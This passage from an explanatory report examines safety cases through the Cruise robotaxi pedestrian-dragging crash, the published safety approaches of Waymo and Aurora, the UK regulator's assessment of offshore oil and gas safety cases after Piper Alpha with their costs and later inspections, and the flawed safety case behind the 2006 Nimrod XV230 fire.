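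For now, companies have to combine several standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for self-driving cars, so it adds UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman pieced together the sequence from the two firms' reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

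The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, the pedestrian walked onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her own signal.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps in front of the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 |
| 5.3 before | She leaves that lane, while the car keeps accelerating | 13.5 |
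| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | 17.6 |
| 0.78 before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| 0.25 before | The car sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 after | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | It sets off to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 after | It stops with a wheel on her legs | 0 |

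Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. An analysis limited to malfunctions would therefore have found nothing, and Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiencies.

About two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the self-driving car's software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But according to Exponent, the system "did not consider the potential of a collision" between them, so the car did not slow down. It would have avoided hitting her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane.

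The second was that somebody might be under the car after a crash. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to those by pulling out of traffic. Engineers call this reaching a "minimal risk condition". It reduces the risk of another collision, but it is safe only if nobody is trapped underneath. In a GSN diagram that assumption belongs in an oval marked "A", where a reviewer could have asked what would happen if it were false.

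Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Part of the pedestrian's legs was visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

The investigators were less critical of the car in other respects. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the car had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That was true before the first collision, but Koopman points out from the same investigation that the car lost steady track of her about two seconds before hitting her. Quinn Emanuel rightly stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled, but a driverless car has to share the road with bad drivers.

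Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replied that it is quite foreseeable for a vehicle to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. He is right, at least about the pull-over, although any accident is easier to foresee afterwards and he has a professional stake in the approach behind UL 4600. Cruise did not need to predict the exact chain of events to ask whether a car that had just hit something should move before anyone had looked under it.

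Remote staff could not have helped in time. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and was already pulling over when the assistance centre connected. A safety argument that relied on the centre's staff to prevent this kind of accident would have failed however well Cruise had trained them.

Koopman suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged the pull-over design, although the investigators did not give this reason. If so, Cruise created a new hazard while reducing another. The remedy was a fairly simple software update. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

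Both investigations excluded Cruise's safety engineering practices, so they do not establish whether its engineers had failed to list these hazards or had listed them and judged them too unlikely to matter. The distinction is important because an unlisted hazard calls for a better search, while a dismissed one calls for somebody to challenge the engineers' judgement. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash, largely because Cruise had not drawn officials' attention to the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

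### Waymo and Aurora

Developers need a safety argument before they launch because they cannot prove safety by driving. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The calculation used for the Sizewell B software implies that a fleet would have to drive about 460 million miles without a death to show, with 99 percent confidence, that its death rate was below one per 100 million miles. Developers would also have to ask after every major software change whether the earlier miles still counted.

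Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published its method for building a safety case in 2023. The method groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's equipment, its behaviour on the road or the daily running of the service. The third group matters because a taxi can drive perfectly and still leave a passenger somewhere dangerous. Waymo did not publish the complete argument and evidence, so outsiders could judge whether these categories were sensible but not whether Waymo had found every hazard within them.

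Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, also published the structure of its safety case. In the spring of 2025 it announced that the case for its first route was complete and began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its safety case showed the observer was unnecessary. Outsiders could not tell which company was right without seeing the evidence, but the two companies had evidently not agreed before the launch on what the truck itself had to be shown to do.

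## What the regulator found offshore and what it cost to put right

Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had the whole safety case and could ask for anything missing, unlike the outsiders trying to judge Aurora's trucks. The inspectors had until 30 November 1995 to decide on every existing installation.

### How HSE worked through 216 cases

HSE had agreed with the industry to start with 61 "exemplars", including at least one case from every operator. Oil & Gas Journal explained that these would give HSE practice on a range of installations and give operators early warning of what HSE expected.

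An assessor who found a problem usually raised it informally first. If that did not settle the matter, HSE sent the company a written Issue Note in one of four grades:

- Level 1: the company had to resolve the issue before HSE could accept the case.
- Level 2: the issue might prevent acceptance.
- Level 3: HSE was making an enquiry, such as a request for more information.
- Level 4: HSE was confirming progress, such as the end of a stage of the assessment.

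The case manager then recommended a decision to senior staff, and HSE sent the result to the company and the workforce's representatives. A company that disagreed could ask the members of the Executive to review the decision, though none had needed to by March 1995.

By 31 March 1995, HSE had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, of which one Level 1 note and 42 Level 2 notes were still unresolved. That is between three and six serious notes per case, depending on how many concerned cases that HSE was still assessing. The numbers fell sharply after May 1994, but HSE had changed how it used the notes, so the fall does not show that the later cases were better.

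*U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1995) later gave final figures from an HSE official, who said HSE had demanded 22 major engineering changes and 694 lesser ones. These are probably the final totals for Level 1 and Level 2 notes, since they follow on closely from the March figures, in which case "changes" is the wrong word for most of them.

### One note in ten changed something

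HSE checked what the notes led to in a limited number of cases. About 45 percent of the notes concerned engineering, 40 percent hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15 percent management. Only about 10 percent led to what HSE called tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to how the company managed safety. For another 45 percent the company clarified its argument, and for the remaining 45 percent it sent extra information.

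A sceptic could say that nine in ten notes improved only the document. If the sample was typical, the 588 notes led to about 60 real improvements across more than 200 installations. Some people in the industry complained that the exercise had created a lot of paperwork and made nobody safer.

But the 10 percent covers only changes made after HSE had put its concern in writing. It leaves out changes made after an informal conversation with an assessor, and any made before the case was submitted. Companies knew that inspectors would probe their cases, so they had good reason to fix obvious problems first. Before Shell submitted the case for Cormorant A, for example, it provided more breathing apparatus for escaping from the living quarters, improved the system for releasing pressure and upgraded the explosion vents in some modules.

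HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as great as the direct one, but admitted that it could not easily measure it. The argument is reasonable, but it can be stretched to give the regulations credit for every improvement. By November 1991, a year before the government made the regulations, companies had checked about 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them. They had also fitted 57 systems for closing off pipelines on the seabed, where only 10 had existed before Piper Alpha. The disaster and a separate valve regulation of 1989 explain much of this work. HSE's evaluation does not include a count of the changes that each company made because of its own safety case analysis, which HSE would have needed to separate the effects.

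The clarifications may have had some value too, because a company asked to explain itself to an inspector may discover that it can't. HSE did not say whether its sample included Level 3 notes. It often used those to request information, so including them would lower the share that led to real changes.

### Mooring lines, lifeboats and a rig that left

HSE published 12 examples of major changes that followed from its questions. Their estimated costs ran from about £10,000 to about £8 million.

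HSE raised the possibility that a floating production platform's mooring system would fail catastrophically, and the operator replaced six of the inner mooring lines. The owner of a floating drilling rig could not justify its assumption that people could reach the rear lifeboats during a fire, and agreed to add heat protection along the routes from the temporary refuge. Amoco's engineers had looked for this kind of gap when they drew heat zones on their deck plans.

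On a fixed platform, HSE questioned whether the emergency power supply for the refuge's ventilation was reliable, and the operator agreed to modify the supply. Piper Alpha lost its main power in the first explosion, so a refuge that depends on powered equipment to control its air needs a supply that will survive an explosion. Another rig owner could not show that it could pump out the pump rooms in the lower hull if they flooded, so it installed more powered valves with a battery backup and moved the controls.

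In HSE's most drastic example, the owner of a drilling rig had not shown that the risk to the crew was tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. This made British workers safer, but if the rig found work elsewhere, another crew took on the risk.

Some of these faults could have been found without a safety case. Two of the 12 examples were rigs whose mud/gas separators, which remove gas from drilling mud as it returns from the well, did not meet British standards. An inspector could have found this by checking the separators against the standards. The lifeboat routes are better evidence for safety cases, because you have to work out where a fire might be before you know to shield a walkway from it.

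Sometimes HSE changed the timing of the work more than its content. On one fixed platform, the operator brought forward safety improvements, including fireproofing for parts of the structure, by up to a year. HSE used its formal enforcement powers on only one installation during this period.

### Problems common to the whole industry

Assessors also kept finding gaps that an operator could not easily fix alone. The most basic was the lack of meaningful performance standards for gas and fire detection, fireproofing and the safe operating limits of process equipment.

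A performance standard states what a piece of safety equipment has to achieve, in terms that somebody can check. In a made-up example, the detectors in a compressor room might have to spot any gas cloud more than five metres across within 30 seconds. Without such a standard, an operator can show that all 20 of its detectors work, but not that 20 are enough. The fuel warning lamp in the previous section passed its test for much the same reason. HSE expected new regulations on fire and explosion to deal with the problem. But in August 1996 Baily, an HSE inspector, reported in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that companies were still finding it hard to set standards that were both meaningful and measurable.

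HSE also doubted how far the certificate of fitness, which every installation had to have, justified an operator's claim that its equipment was sound. In 1996 the government replaced certificates with a requirement for an independent, competent person to verify the equipment that safety depends on. HSE later paid for a study of the costs and benefits of this change, *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*.

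HSE's list also included how much risk calculation was "suitable and sufficient" for drilling and accommodation units, how detailed the scale drawings in a case should be, and how well jack-up rigs would keep water out if their hulls were damaged. Nearly all of these gaps concerned the standards for judging an installation. For gas detection, for example, there was not yet a good standard that an assessor could ask an operator to meet.

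### All accepted, many on promises

By the deadline, HSE had accepted 225 cases and refused none, according to Baily. This could mean that the cases were good, that companies corrected or withdrew the bad ones, or that HSE was reluctant to refuse.

The timetable gives some grounds for suspicion. By the end of March 1995, HSE had completed 92 assessments, against a planned 118, and had accepted only 89 cases. It accepted another 136 in the last eight months, or 17 a month, compared with fewer than 6 a month between the deadline for submissions and the end of March. HSE also used the number of acceptances as a main measure of its own progress, which is awkward because it is supposed to be willing to refuse cases.

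There are also innocent explanations. HSE was assessing many cases at once, so many may have been nearly ready in March. Its assessors had learned from the exemplars. HSE had also used 13 Level 1 notes to tell companies that it would not accept their cases as they stood. A company that received one would normally fix the problem long before a formal refusal, because it would otherwise lose the platform's income.

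HSE's main compromise, which Baily openly acknowledged, was to accept many safety cases on the basis of a programme of later work, because operators did not have time to finish every improvement that ALARP required. Some of these programmes included further analysis as well as new equipment, so HSE accepted those cases before their safety arguments were complete.

These promises were legally binding because they were part of an accepted case. But by August 1996 the market had changed, the industry was running a campaign to cut costs, and companies were reconsidering some of the measures they had promised. They argued that they could achieve the same aims in other ways. That may often have been true, since a better calculation can show that a planned fire wall would do little good. But while HSE could stop production before acceptance by withholding its decision, afterwards it had to enforce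 a promise on a platform that was running lawfully. Requiring significant improvements to be finished before the decision, as the nuclear inspectors later proposed, would have avoided much of this problem.

### Where £971 million went

Researchers from the University of Aberdeen collected costs from 16 oil and gas companies and 3 drilling companies for the Health and Safety Executive. They asked only for spending beyond the cost of normal operations. The table covers 1992 to 1995, in each year's prices. They surveyed the companies in early 1995, so that year's £309 million was largely a forecast.

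| What the companies paid for | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cases for existing installations | 102.1 | 11% |
| Writing cases for new installations, and revisions | 32.3 | 3% |
| Temporary refuges | 201.7 | 21% |
| Moving or separating living quarters | 120.5 | 12% |
| Emergency shutdown and seabed valves | 77.5 | 8% |
| Gas detection | 69.7 | 7% |
| Fireproofing and firefighting systems | 42.0 | 4% |
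| Evacuation, escape and rescue | 27.9 | 3% |
| Other remedial work | 240.3 | 25% |
| Safety management, safety staff, training and permits | 56.7 | 6% |
| Total, including £0.3 million not classified | 971.0 | 100% |

Writing the safety cases cost £134.5 million, or 14 percent of the total, while remedial work on the installations cost £779.6 million, or 80 percent. The writing peaked in 1993, when companies had to submit cases for existing installations, and the remedial work peaked a year later.

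Shell's figures show the same pattern more strongly. The company had to produce 29 cases, more than any other operator. Each cost £1 million to £1.5 million to write, while the remedial work averaged about £20 million per installation, more than ten times as much.

Refuges and living quarters together accounted for a third of the spending, which is consistent with Wendes's earlier fear that refuges would draw effort away from other dangers. It doesn't prove that the spending was excessive, since smoke in the living quarters caused most of the known deaths on Piper Alpha. "Other" remedial work is the largest line in the table, which makes it hard to judge how well the companies chose their priorities.

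One of the smallest expenses was improving the permit-to-work system, the paperwork showing a crew which equipment is out of use. This system had failed on Piper Alpha, where one shift removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance and the next shift, not knowing this, tried to start the pump. The 19 companies spent £4.9 million on their permit systems, or 0.5% of the total. Some had already revised them soon after the disaster, and changing a form costs far less than changing a steel wall. Spending is therefore a poor guide to what mattered most, and many managers told the researchers that changes in management had done more for safety than the equipment.

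The same companies had spent another £878 million between 1988 and 1992, before the regulations took effect. More than half of that, £465 million, went on emergency shutdown valves.

### £1.2 billion or £5 billion

The researchers scaled up the survey results by assuming that other companies had spent about as much as surveyed companies of similar size. They estimated that the safety case regulations had cost the whole industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, in that year's prices. All the extra safety spending since Piper Alpha came to between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion.

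HSE's economists had forecast that the regulations would cost £1.23 billion to £2.05 billion over the same period. HSE was pleased that the result fell at the bottom of the range, but this was a weak test of the forecast. The economists had revised it in September 1994, when companies had already written most of the cases and done much of the remedial work, and then reworked it to make the comparison.

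The estimate also leaves out much management time, because only six oil companies included the hours of their managers and senior executives. The researchers thought about £100 million was missing, nearly twice the £56 million the companies had reported for all internal costs. HSE attributed about half of the missing amount to the safety case regulations. This would not change the total much, but it matters to a company planning its first safety case, because senior people's time is easy to treat as free.

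In December 1995 the operators' association gave a far higher figure. It said that meeting the new offshore regulations had cost £5 billion for 219 installations. That is about £23 million each, close to what Shell had reported for its own installations.

The association's figure was higher partly because it covered more than the safety case regulations. But even the researchers' total for everything since Piper Alpha, including valves, was only about half of the association's £5 billion. The rest of the difference is hard to explain because the association published no breakdown. The two sides may have defined safety spending differently. In 1993 the association's technical director had said that companies did not normally identify safety spending separately, because it was an integral part of the business. For example, an operator that replaces an ageing accommodation block with a safer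 and more comfortable one can reasonably count all or only some of the cost as safety spending.

The association also had a reason to prefer a large number, because it made its members look committed to safety and further regulation look expensive. The Aberdeen estimate is better because it itemises the spending and counts only additional spending, but it also depends on what companies chose to report.

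### Benefits of less than £20 million

When the researchers asked about financial benefits, the companies could quantify less than £20 million in total from 1988 to 1995. All of them said the regulations had brought considerable benefits they could not price, such as fewer accidents and less lost production.

A low figure in 1995 was to be expected, because HSE's economists had warned that the benefits would be modest at first. They had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over the 15 years to 2006. They expected only £1.1 billion of this to come from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the rest, £1.5 billion to £3.5 billion, from fewer ordinary accidents as companies managed safety better.

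The forecast cost over the same 15 years was £1.55 billion to £2.4 billion. By HSE's own estimate, preventing another Piper Alpha would not have covered that cost, so the financial case depended on fewer ordinary accidents. ALARP does not require a safety measure to pay for itself, but HSE had given the industry a forecast that somebody could later check.

The bills from Piper Alpha help to explain why companies might not have spent this much voluntarily. Kemp and Acheampong (2020), in *Economic and Policy Perspectives in Health, Safety and Environment*, put Occidental's compensation payments at £110 million and the legal fees at about £20 million. These sums exclude the platform and the lost oil, but they are small compared with the cost of rebuilding refuges across the North Sea.

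### What later reviews found

Later rounds were much cheaper. New rules in 2015 required companies to revise their cases to cover environmental risks and some other matters. HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* puts the cost of moving 320 installations to the new rules at about £43 million (range £17 million to £68 million). Moving a production installation cost about £140,000, roughly a tenth of what Shell had paid to write each original case, even before allowing for inflation. The companies were amending arguments they already had, and some found they could reuse much of the work from one installation on the next.

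HSE also concluded that the original regulations had required too many submissions. Simpler regulations followed in 2005, after a further study for HSE, AUPEC's *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999). According to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020), a production platform might have needed 16 submissions over 25 years under the 1992 rules but about 6 under the 2005 rules, mainly because operators no longer had to submit an updated case every three years. HSE could then move staff from reading documents to inspecting installations.

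The evidence on accidents is less clear. In 1995 the operators' association credited its members' investment with a 44 percent fall in the frequency of injuries between 1988-89 and 1993-94. The safety case regulations came into force only in May 1993, so they can have had little direct effect on it, although companies had been preparing for them. The comparison also starts with the year of Piper Alpha, and the association did not say whether its figures included the people killed there. The association also said that the risk of a major disaster had fallen by an estimated 90 percent. HSE's economists had predicted the same reduction before the regulations took effect, and a few years without a disaster could not confirm it.

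The most careful study, *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, examined leaks of oil and gas, which are common enough to count and can start a disaster like Piper Alpha. It covered British waters from 1995 to 2011 and allowed for each installation's type, age, location and depth of water. It found that leaks per installation fell by about 3.2 percent a year, or about 40 percent over the period. The number of the largest leaks fell further, from an average of 19 a year in 1997-98 to 3.6 in 2011-12.

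Acheampong and colleagues took this as a sign that the safety case regime was working. The timing makes that less convincing, at least for the first round of cases, because their yearly estimates stay within 8 percent of the 1995 level until 2004 and nearly all the improvement comes after that. (The 2011 estimate is almost five times the 1995 level, so far out of line with the rest that it probably reflects a quirk of the model.) When they included the oil price, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant.

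The data also begin in 1995, after most installations had submitted their cases, so the study cannot compare leaks before and after the regulations. If operators fixed their worst leaks between 1988 and 1994, the data would not show the improvement. The study could not account for how much each company had spent on maintenance and safety, because the companies keep those figures confidential.

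## After acceptance: unused cases and the fault the Nimrod case missed

A safety case does little to prevent a leak unless the people who run and repair the platform know what it requires of them. Most of them had little to do with writing the first offshore cases. Baily, the HSE inspector, said in 1996 that project teams on land had generally managed the work and used consultants extensively. The consultants' involvement ended when HSE accepted the case.

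### What managers and workers thought

The University of Aberdeen researchers who collected the costs for the Health and Safety Executive also interviewed 78 managers about their views of the new system. These included 18 board members and 16 offshore installation managers, who run the platforms.

Most of the managers valued the changes in procedures, attitudes and management above the new equipment. Some said that equipment such as a fire wall protects against rare disasters, whereas better management affects the work every day. It is less clear that the safety cases caused these changes. Of the 21 companies that had to submit cases, 9 said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and 10 of the other 12 named Lord Cullen's report as the main influence. One manager called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence", because the company was already changing.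 But Cullen's report had recommended safety cases, so some of the companies that credited the report may have been preparing to write one.

The managers' most common worry was that detailed rules would return, though they were mostly thinking of the newer regulations on fire and explosion. Many also complained about paperwork, which continued after the case was finished because supervisors offshore now had to document more of their procedures. Drilling companies objected that the regulations were a response to a fire on a production platform and had little to do with drilling. One manager resented having to write separate cases for installations of identical design. Three smaller companies were too busy to take part in the survey, so it may understate the burden on smaller companies. One manager, however, said that the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles", which is close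 to what Cullen had hoped for.

The researchers also gave questionnaires to workers flying out to their installations, and 1,102 returned them. Of these, 72 percent said they were more confident that somebody was managing the risks now that every installation needed an accepted safety case, and only eight people said they were less confident.

Many of them were confident in the safety cases but misunderstood what they were. More than one in five thought that HSE wrote them, and almost one in four thought that a case was a set of HSE instructions to improve safety. A mechanic who knows that his own company wrote the case can tell his supervisor that it describes a pump wrongly, but he is less likely to think he can correct it if he believes it came from the government. Even among safety representatives, who speak for the crew, 19 percent did not know that managers had a legal duty to consult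 them while preparing the case.

Nearly three-quarters of the workers had received some information about the regulations, but few had been formally trained on them. Over a quarter wanted to know more, and many of those asked for short summaries or information about their own part of the installation. The work had still affected them in other ways. Among people who had spent at least a year on the same installation, 53 percent had noticed changes in how it was managed since the start of 1993, and workers said about 70 percent of the changes they listed made them feel safer.

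### How a platform drifts away from its case

Baily thought companies were tempted to treat acceptance as the end of a project. The detailed risk calculations had made the documents hard for crews to connect with their daily work, and offshore practice could easily drift from what the operator had promised.

Suppose a safety case assumes that a fire door at the entrance to the temporary refuge stays shut. On a hot day, the crew wedge it open to let in air. They haven't been told that the calculation of how long the refuge will keep out smoke depends on that door. The case is now wrong and the operator is breaking the law, but nobody on board realises it.

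By August 1996 HSE had used its legal powers to make an operator keep a promise in its safety case to pass on essential information about controlling hazards. Baily suggested two remedies: rewriting the case as a short, logical summary with the technical detail in appendices, or giving each group of workers a summary of the hazards and controls that concerned them. With such a summary, a crane crew could read about dropped loads and skip the chemistry of gas explosions.

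Baily had helped run HSE's assessment of the cases and considered the new system a success, so he had no reason to exaggerate the problem. But he gave no figures. HSE got some a decade later, when it sent inspectors to examine the platforms' physical condition.

### Key Programme 3

HSE ran the Key Programme 3 inspections between 2004 and 2007. In 2002 two workers had died in accidents caused directly by equipment in poor condition, and HSE was increasingly worried about the upkeep of ageing platforms. Powell (2008), then head of HSE's Offshore Division, reported in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that inspectors visited nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 companies. By the time of the inspections, they all needed an accepted safety case to operate legally.

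The inspectors concentrated on safety-critical equipment, which is equipment meant to prevent or limit a major accident, or whose failure could help cause one. Each team of three inspectors usually included specialists from two fields. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, they marked each topic green if it was in order, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and red for a major failing or a breach of the rules.

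Offshore Technology reported that 58 percent of the installations were marked red or amber for the physical state of the plant. It said 16 percent were red, but it is unclear whether that means 16 percent of all the installations or of the 58 percent. HSE called some maintenance backlogs "unacceptable", according to *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (Izundu, 2007). SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine work, which would keep 13 people busy for a year.

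Powell reported that companies were looking after the main structures, pipes and vessels reasonably well, but that valves and other secondary equipment were getting worse. On mobile drilling rigs, inspectors were particularly concerned about the temporary refuge's doors and ventilation and about the water deluge system. All of these had been issues at the time of Piper Alpha, and companies had since spent more on refuges than on any other specific type of remedial work.

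The paperwork for maintenance was often too vague to be useful. HSE had complained in 1995 that the industry lacked meaningful performance standards, and Powell found that some companies still had standards nobody could measure, or used the same standard on installations with different equipment. A measurable standard for an emergency valve sets a maximum closing time, which a mechanic can check. If his work order only requires him to service the valve, he can complete the order and still leave the valve closing too slowly, and managers on land will see a completed job.

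Powell also found evidence that workers did not understand how the safety case, the analysis of major accidents and the equipment they maintained were connected. Baily had described this problem eleven years before the inspections ended.

### How much the safety cases were to blame

The inspections only partly test Baily's warning, because companies had other reasons to neglect their platforms. Oil was cheap in the 1990s, so they cut staff and maintenance. An MP told Parliament that owners had let plants run down because they expected to sell them (Hansard, 2009). Platforms with the same owner often differed widely, so the local managers mattered too. HSE thought companies could improve a great deal without major spending, through better planning, training and standards.

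The findings show that an accepted case did not guarantee a well-maintained platform. They also cast doubt on some of the cases. Many companies had claimed in their cases that their safety management was better than average because they were continuously improving it, but Powell found that few had formal arrangements for doing so. Either HSE's assessors had accepted the claim without seeing good evidence, or the arrangements had since disappeared.

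Chris Allen, of the operators' association Oil & Gas UK, did not accept that the installations were unsafe. He argued that HSE would have had a duty to shut them down if they had been. His argument is fair for the amber installations, since amber could mean a weakness the operator could manage. But between March 2005 and October 2007 HSE issued 18 improvement or prohibition notices over the condition of equipment, against companies including Shell, BP and Total. Allen acknowledged that operators had cut maintenance too far when oil was cheap.

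The managers in 1995 had praised the new approach because it improved everyday work. By 2008 HSE was worried that everyday work had received most of the attention. Steve Walker, an HSE operations manager, told Offshore Technology that companies had been concentrating on hazards such as falls on the stairs and too little on major accidents. Major injuries had fallen from 75 in 1998–99 to 45 in 2007–08. This was a real achievement, but it is almost no guide to the chance of another Piper Alpha, because a company can fit better handrails and still have a deluge system that doesn't work.

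Mobile rigs did better overall than fixed platforms. Powell suggested several reasons, including that a rig has a resale value and that customers inspect it closely before and during a hire. A rig's owner loses money if customers don't like what they find, while a production platform has no such customers. SHP reported in 2009 that a follow-up review had found good progress, but that more work was needed to maintain it.

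Since 1996, operators had been required to have independent verifiers check the equipment. *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, the study that HSE paid for, was meant to compare verification with what would have happened if the old certificates of fitness had continued. The researchers could not find enough cost data for the comparison or separate the effect of verification from that of other changes, so they interviewed people in the industry instead and recommended improvements. As a result, nobody knows how many faults the verifiers caught. They did not prevent the decline that the Key Programme 3 inspectors found, though it might have been worse without them, and Powell thought companies were making too little use of their skills.

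### How the Nimrod caught fire

The first full safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod was wrong about the aircraft, so the RAF could not go back to it, as an operator can with a sound safety case it has neglected.

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to join the air force, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

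The 2009 *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traced the danger to three design decisions made about ten years apart. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air between the engines. In about 1979 the manufacturer's successor added an air-conditioning unit that drew on this duct, so the duct was now hot for much of a flight. In about 1989 the same company fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

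The most likely sequence began with a fuel tank overflowing during refuelling. A valve released the excess outside the aircraft, as designed. Some of it ran back along the fuselage and leaked in through joints and seals. It collected in a compartment called a dry bay, where it touched the duct, which could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic extinguisher.

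Quite possibly, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve and the duct were working normally, as was the Cruise taxi when it dragged a pedestrian. But most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it properly, and there is still some uncertainty about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought a leaking pipe coupling was the second most likely source, but he had no doubt that the duct had ignited the fuel.

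### What the safety case said about the fire

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. The Nimrod's took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

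The people working on the case did list a fire caused by the hot duct, as Hazard H73, but they got many of the facts about it wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* sets out. The ministry created this authority after the accident to regulate military flying.

| What the safety case stated | What was true | How somebody could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| The area had equipment to detect and put out a fire | It had neither | Look in the bay |
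| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight, for air conditioning | Ask the crews |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and some of the rest had gaps or was in poor condition | Inspect the duct |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight | Ask the maintenance crews |
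| Nothing about fuel from the overflow valve getting back in | It had happened before | Read the incident records |

These errors reinforced each other. When an engineer believes that fuel hardly ever leaks, the duct is seldom hot, and an extinguisher would deal with any fire, each belief makes the others seem less worth checking. If each one makes its probability look ten times smaller than it is, an analyst who multiplies the three probabilities correctly will still understate the danger by a factor of a thousand.

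Asking the people who flew and repaired the aircraft would have been enough to correct most of the errors, but nobody did. Haddon-Cave found that none of the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the case, and very few knew that it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester. The overflow route was harder to spot, because an engineer had to connect a valve in one part of the aircraft with a hot pipe further back, although the records contained the clue.

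### Forty percent open

BAE Systems finished its part of the work with 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning somebody still had to deal with them. It left 30 percent "unclassified", with no severity rating. Hazard H73 was both open and unclassified.

A safety case with open hazards can still be a good one. Kelly and McDermid had advised companies to mark where work remained, and an honest list of unfinished work is more useful than a false claim of success. The Nimrod team at the ministry could have worked through such a list. But at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the job properly and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified.

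The ministry's team could still have found this out by reading the reports carefully. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project with too little supervision, and signed off the work. QinetiQ signed it off too, without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. Haddon-Cave later told his nuclear industry audience that the work was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

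The ministry's team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself. It rated H73 "tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate. H73 had until then been marked as unfinished, but the new rating made it look as though somebody had examined the danger and found it acceptable.

In November 2004, while the safety case was being prepared, the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod, XV227, burst. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

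### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that nearly everybody involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew.

The belief that the aircraft was safe explains a lot of otherwise strange behaviour. People who held it could treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, and saw no point in visiting the base or reading several volumes of reports before signing them. They could leave the project to a junior manager because they thought nothing depended on it. Nobody had to decide to ignore a danger, because they assumed there was none to find.

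The record was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. The aircraft had changed during those 30 years. The duct, the air-conditioning unit and the permanent refuelling equipment were only present together from about 1989, so at most 16 of those years tested the whole combination. The air force also started using its Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s. The fleet had a long history of fuel leaks, which people had come to regard as normal. These leaks could lead to fires and crashes, but the record looked clean because it counted only the fires and crashes themselves.

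The ministry's finances made this worse. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 percent in five years while it reorganised, and Haddon-Cave concluded that this distracted people from safety. He also pointed out that XV230 would probably have stopped flying before September 2006 if its replacement had not been late.

He was certain that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The evidence supports him fairly well, although such claims are easy to make afterwards, when everybody knows which of the many hazards mattered. H73 was already on the list, and an engineer who looked into the bay and talked to a flight crew would have learned that it contained a hot duct, in use throughout the flight, and no fire protection. That should have stopped anyone from calling the hazard tolerable, however the fuel got in.

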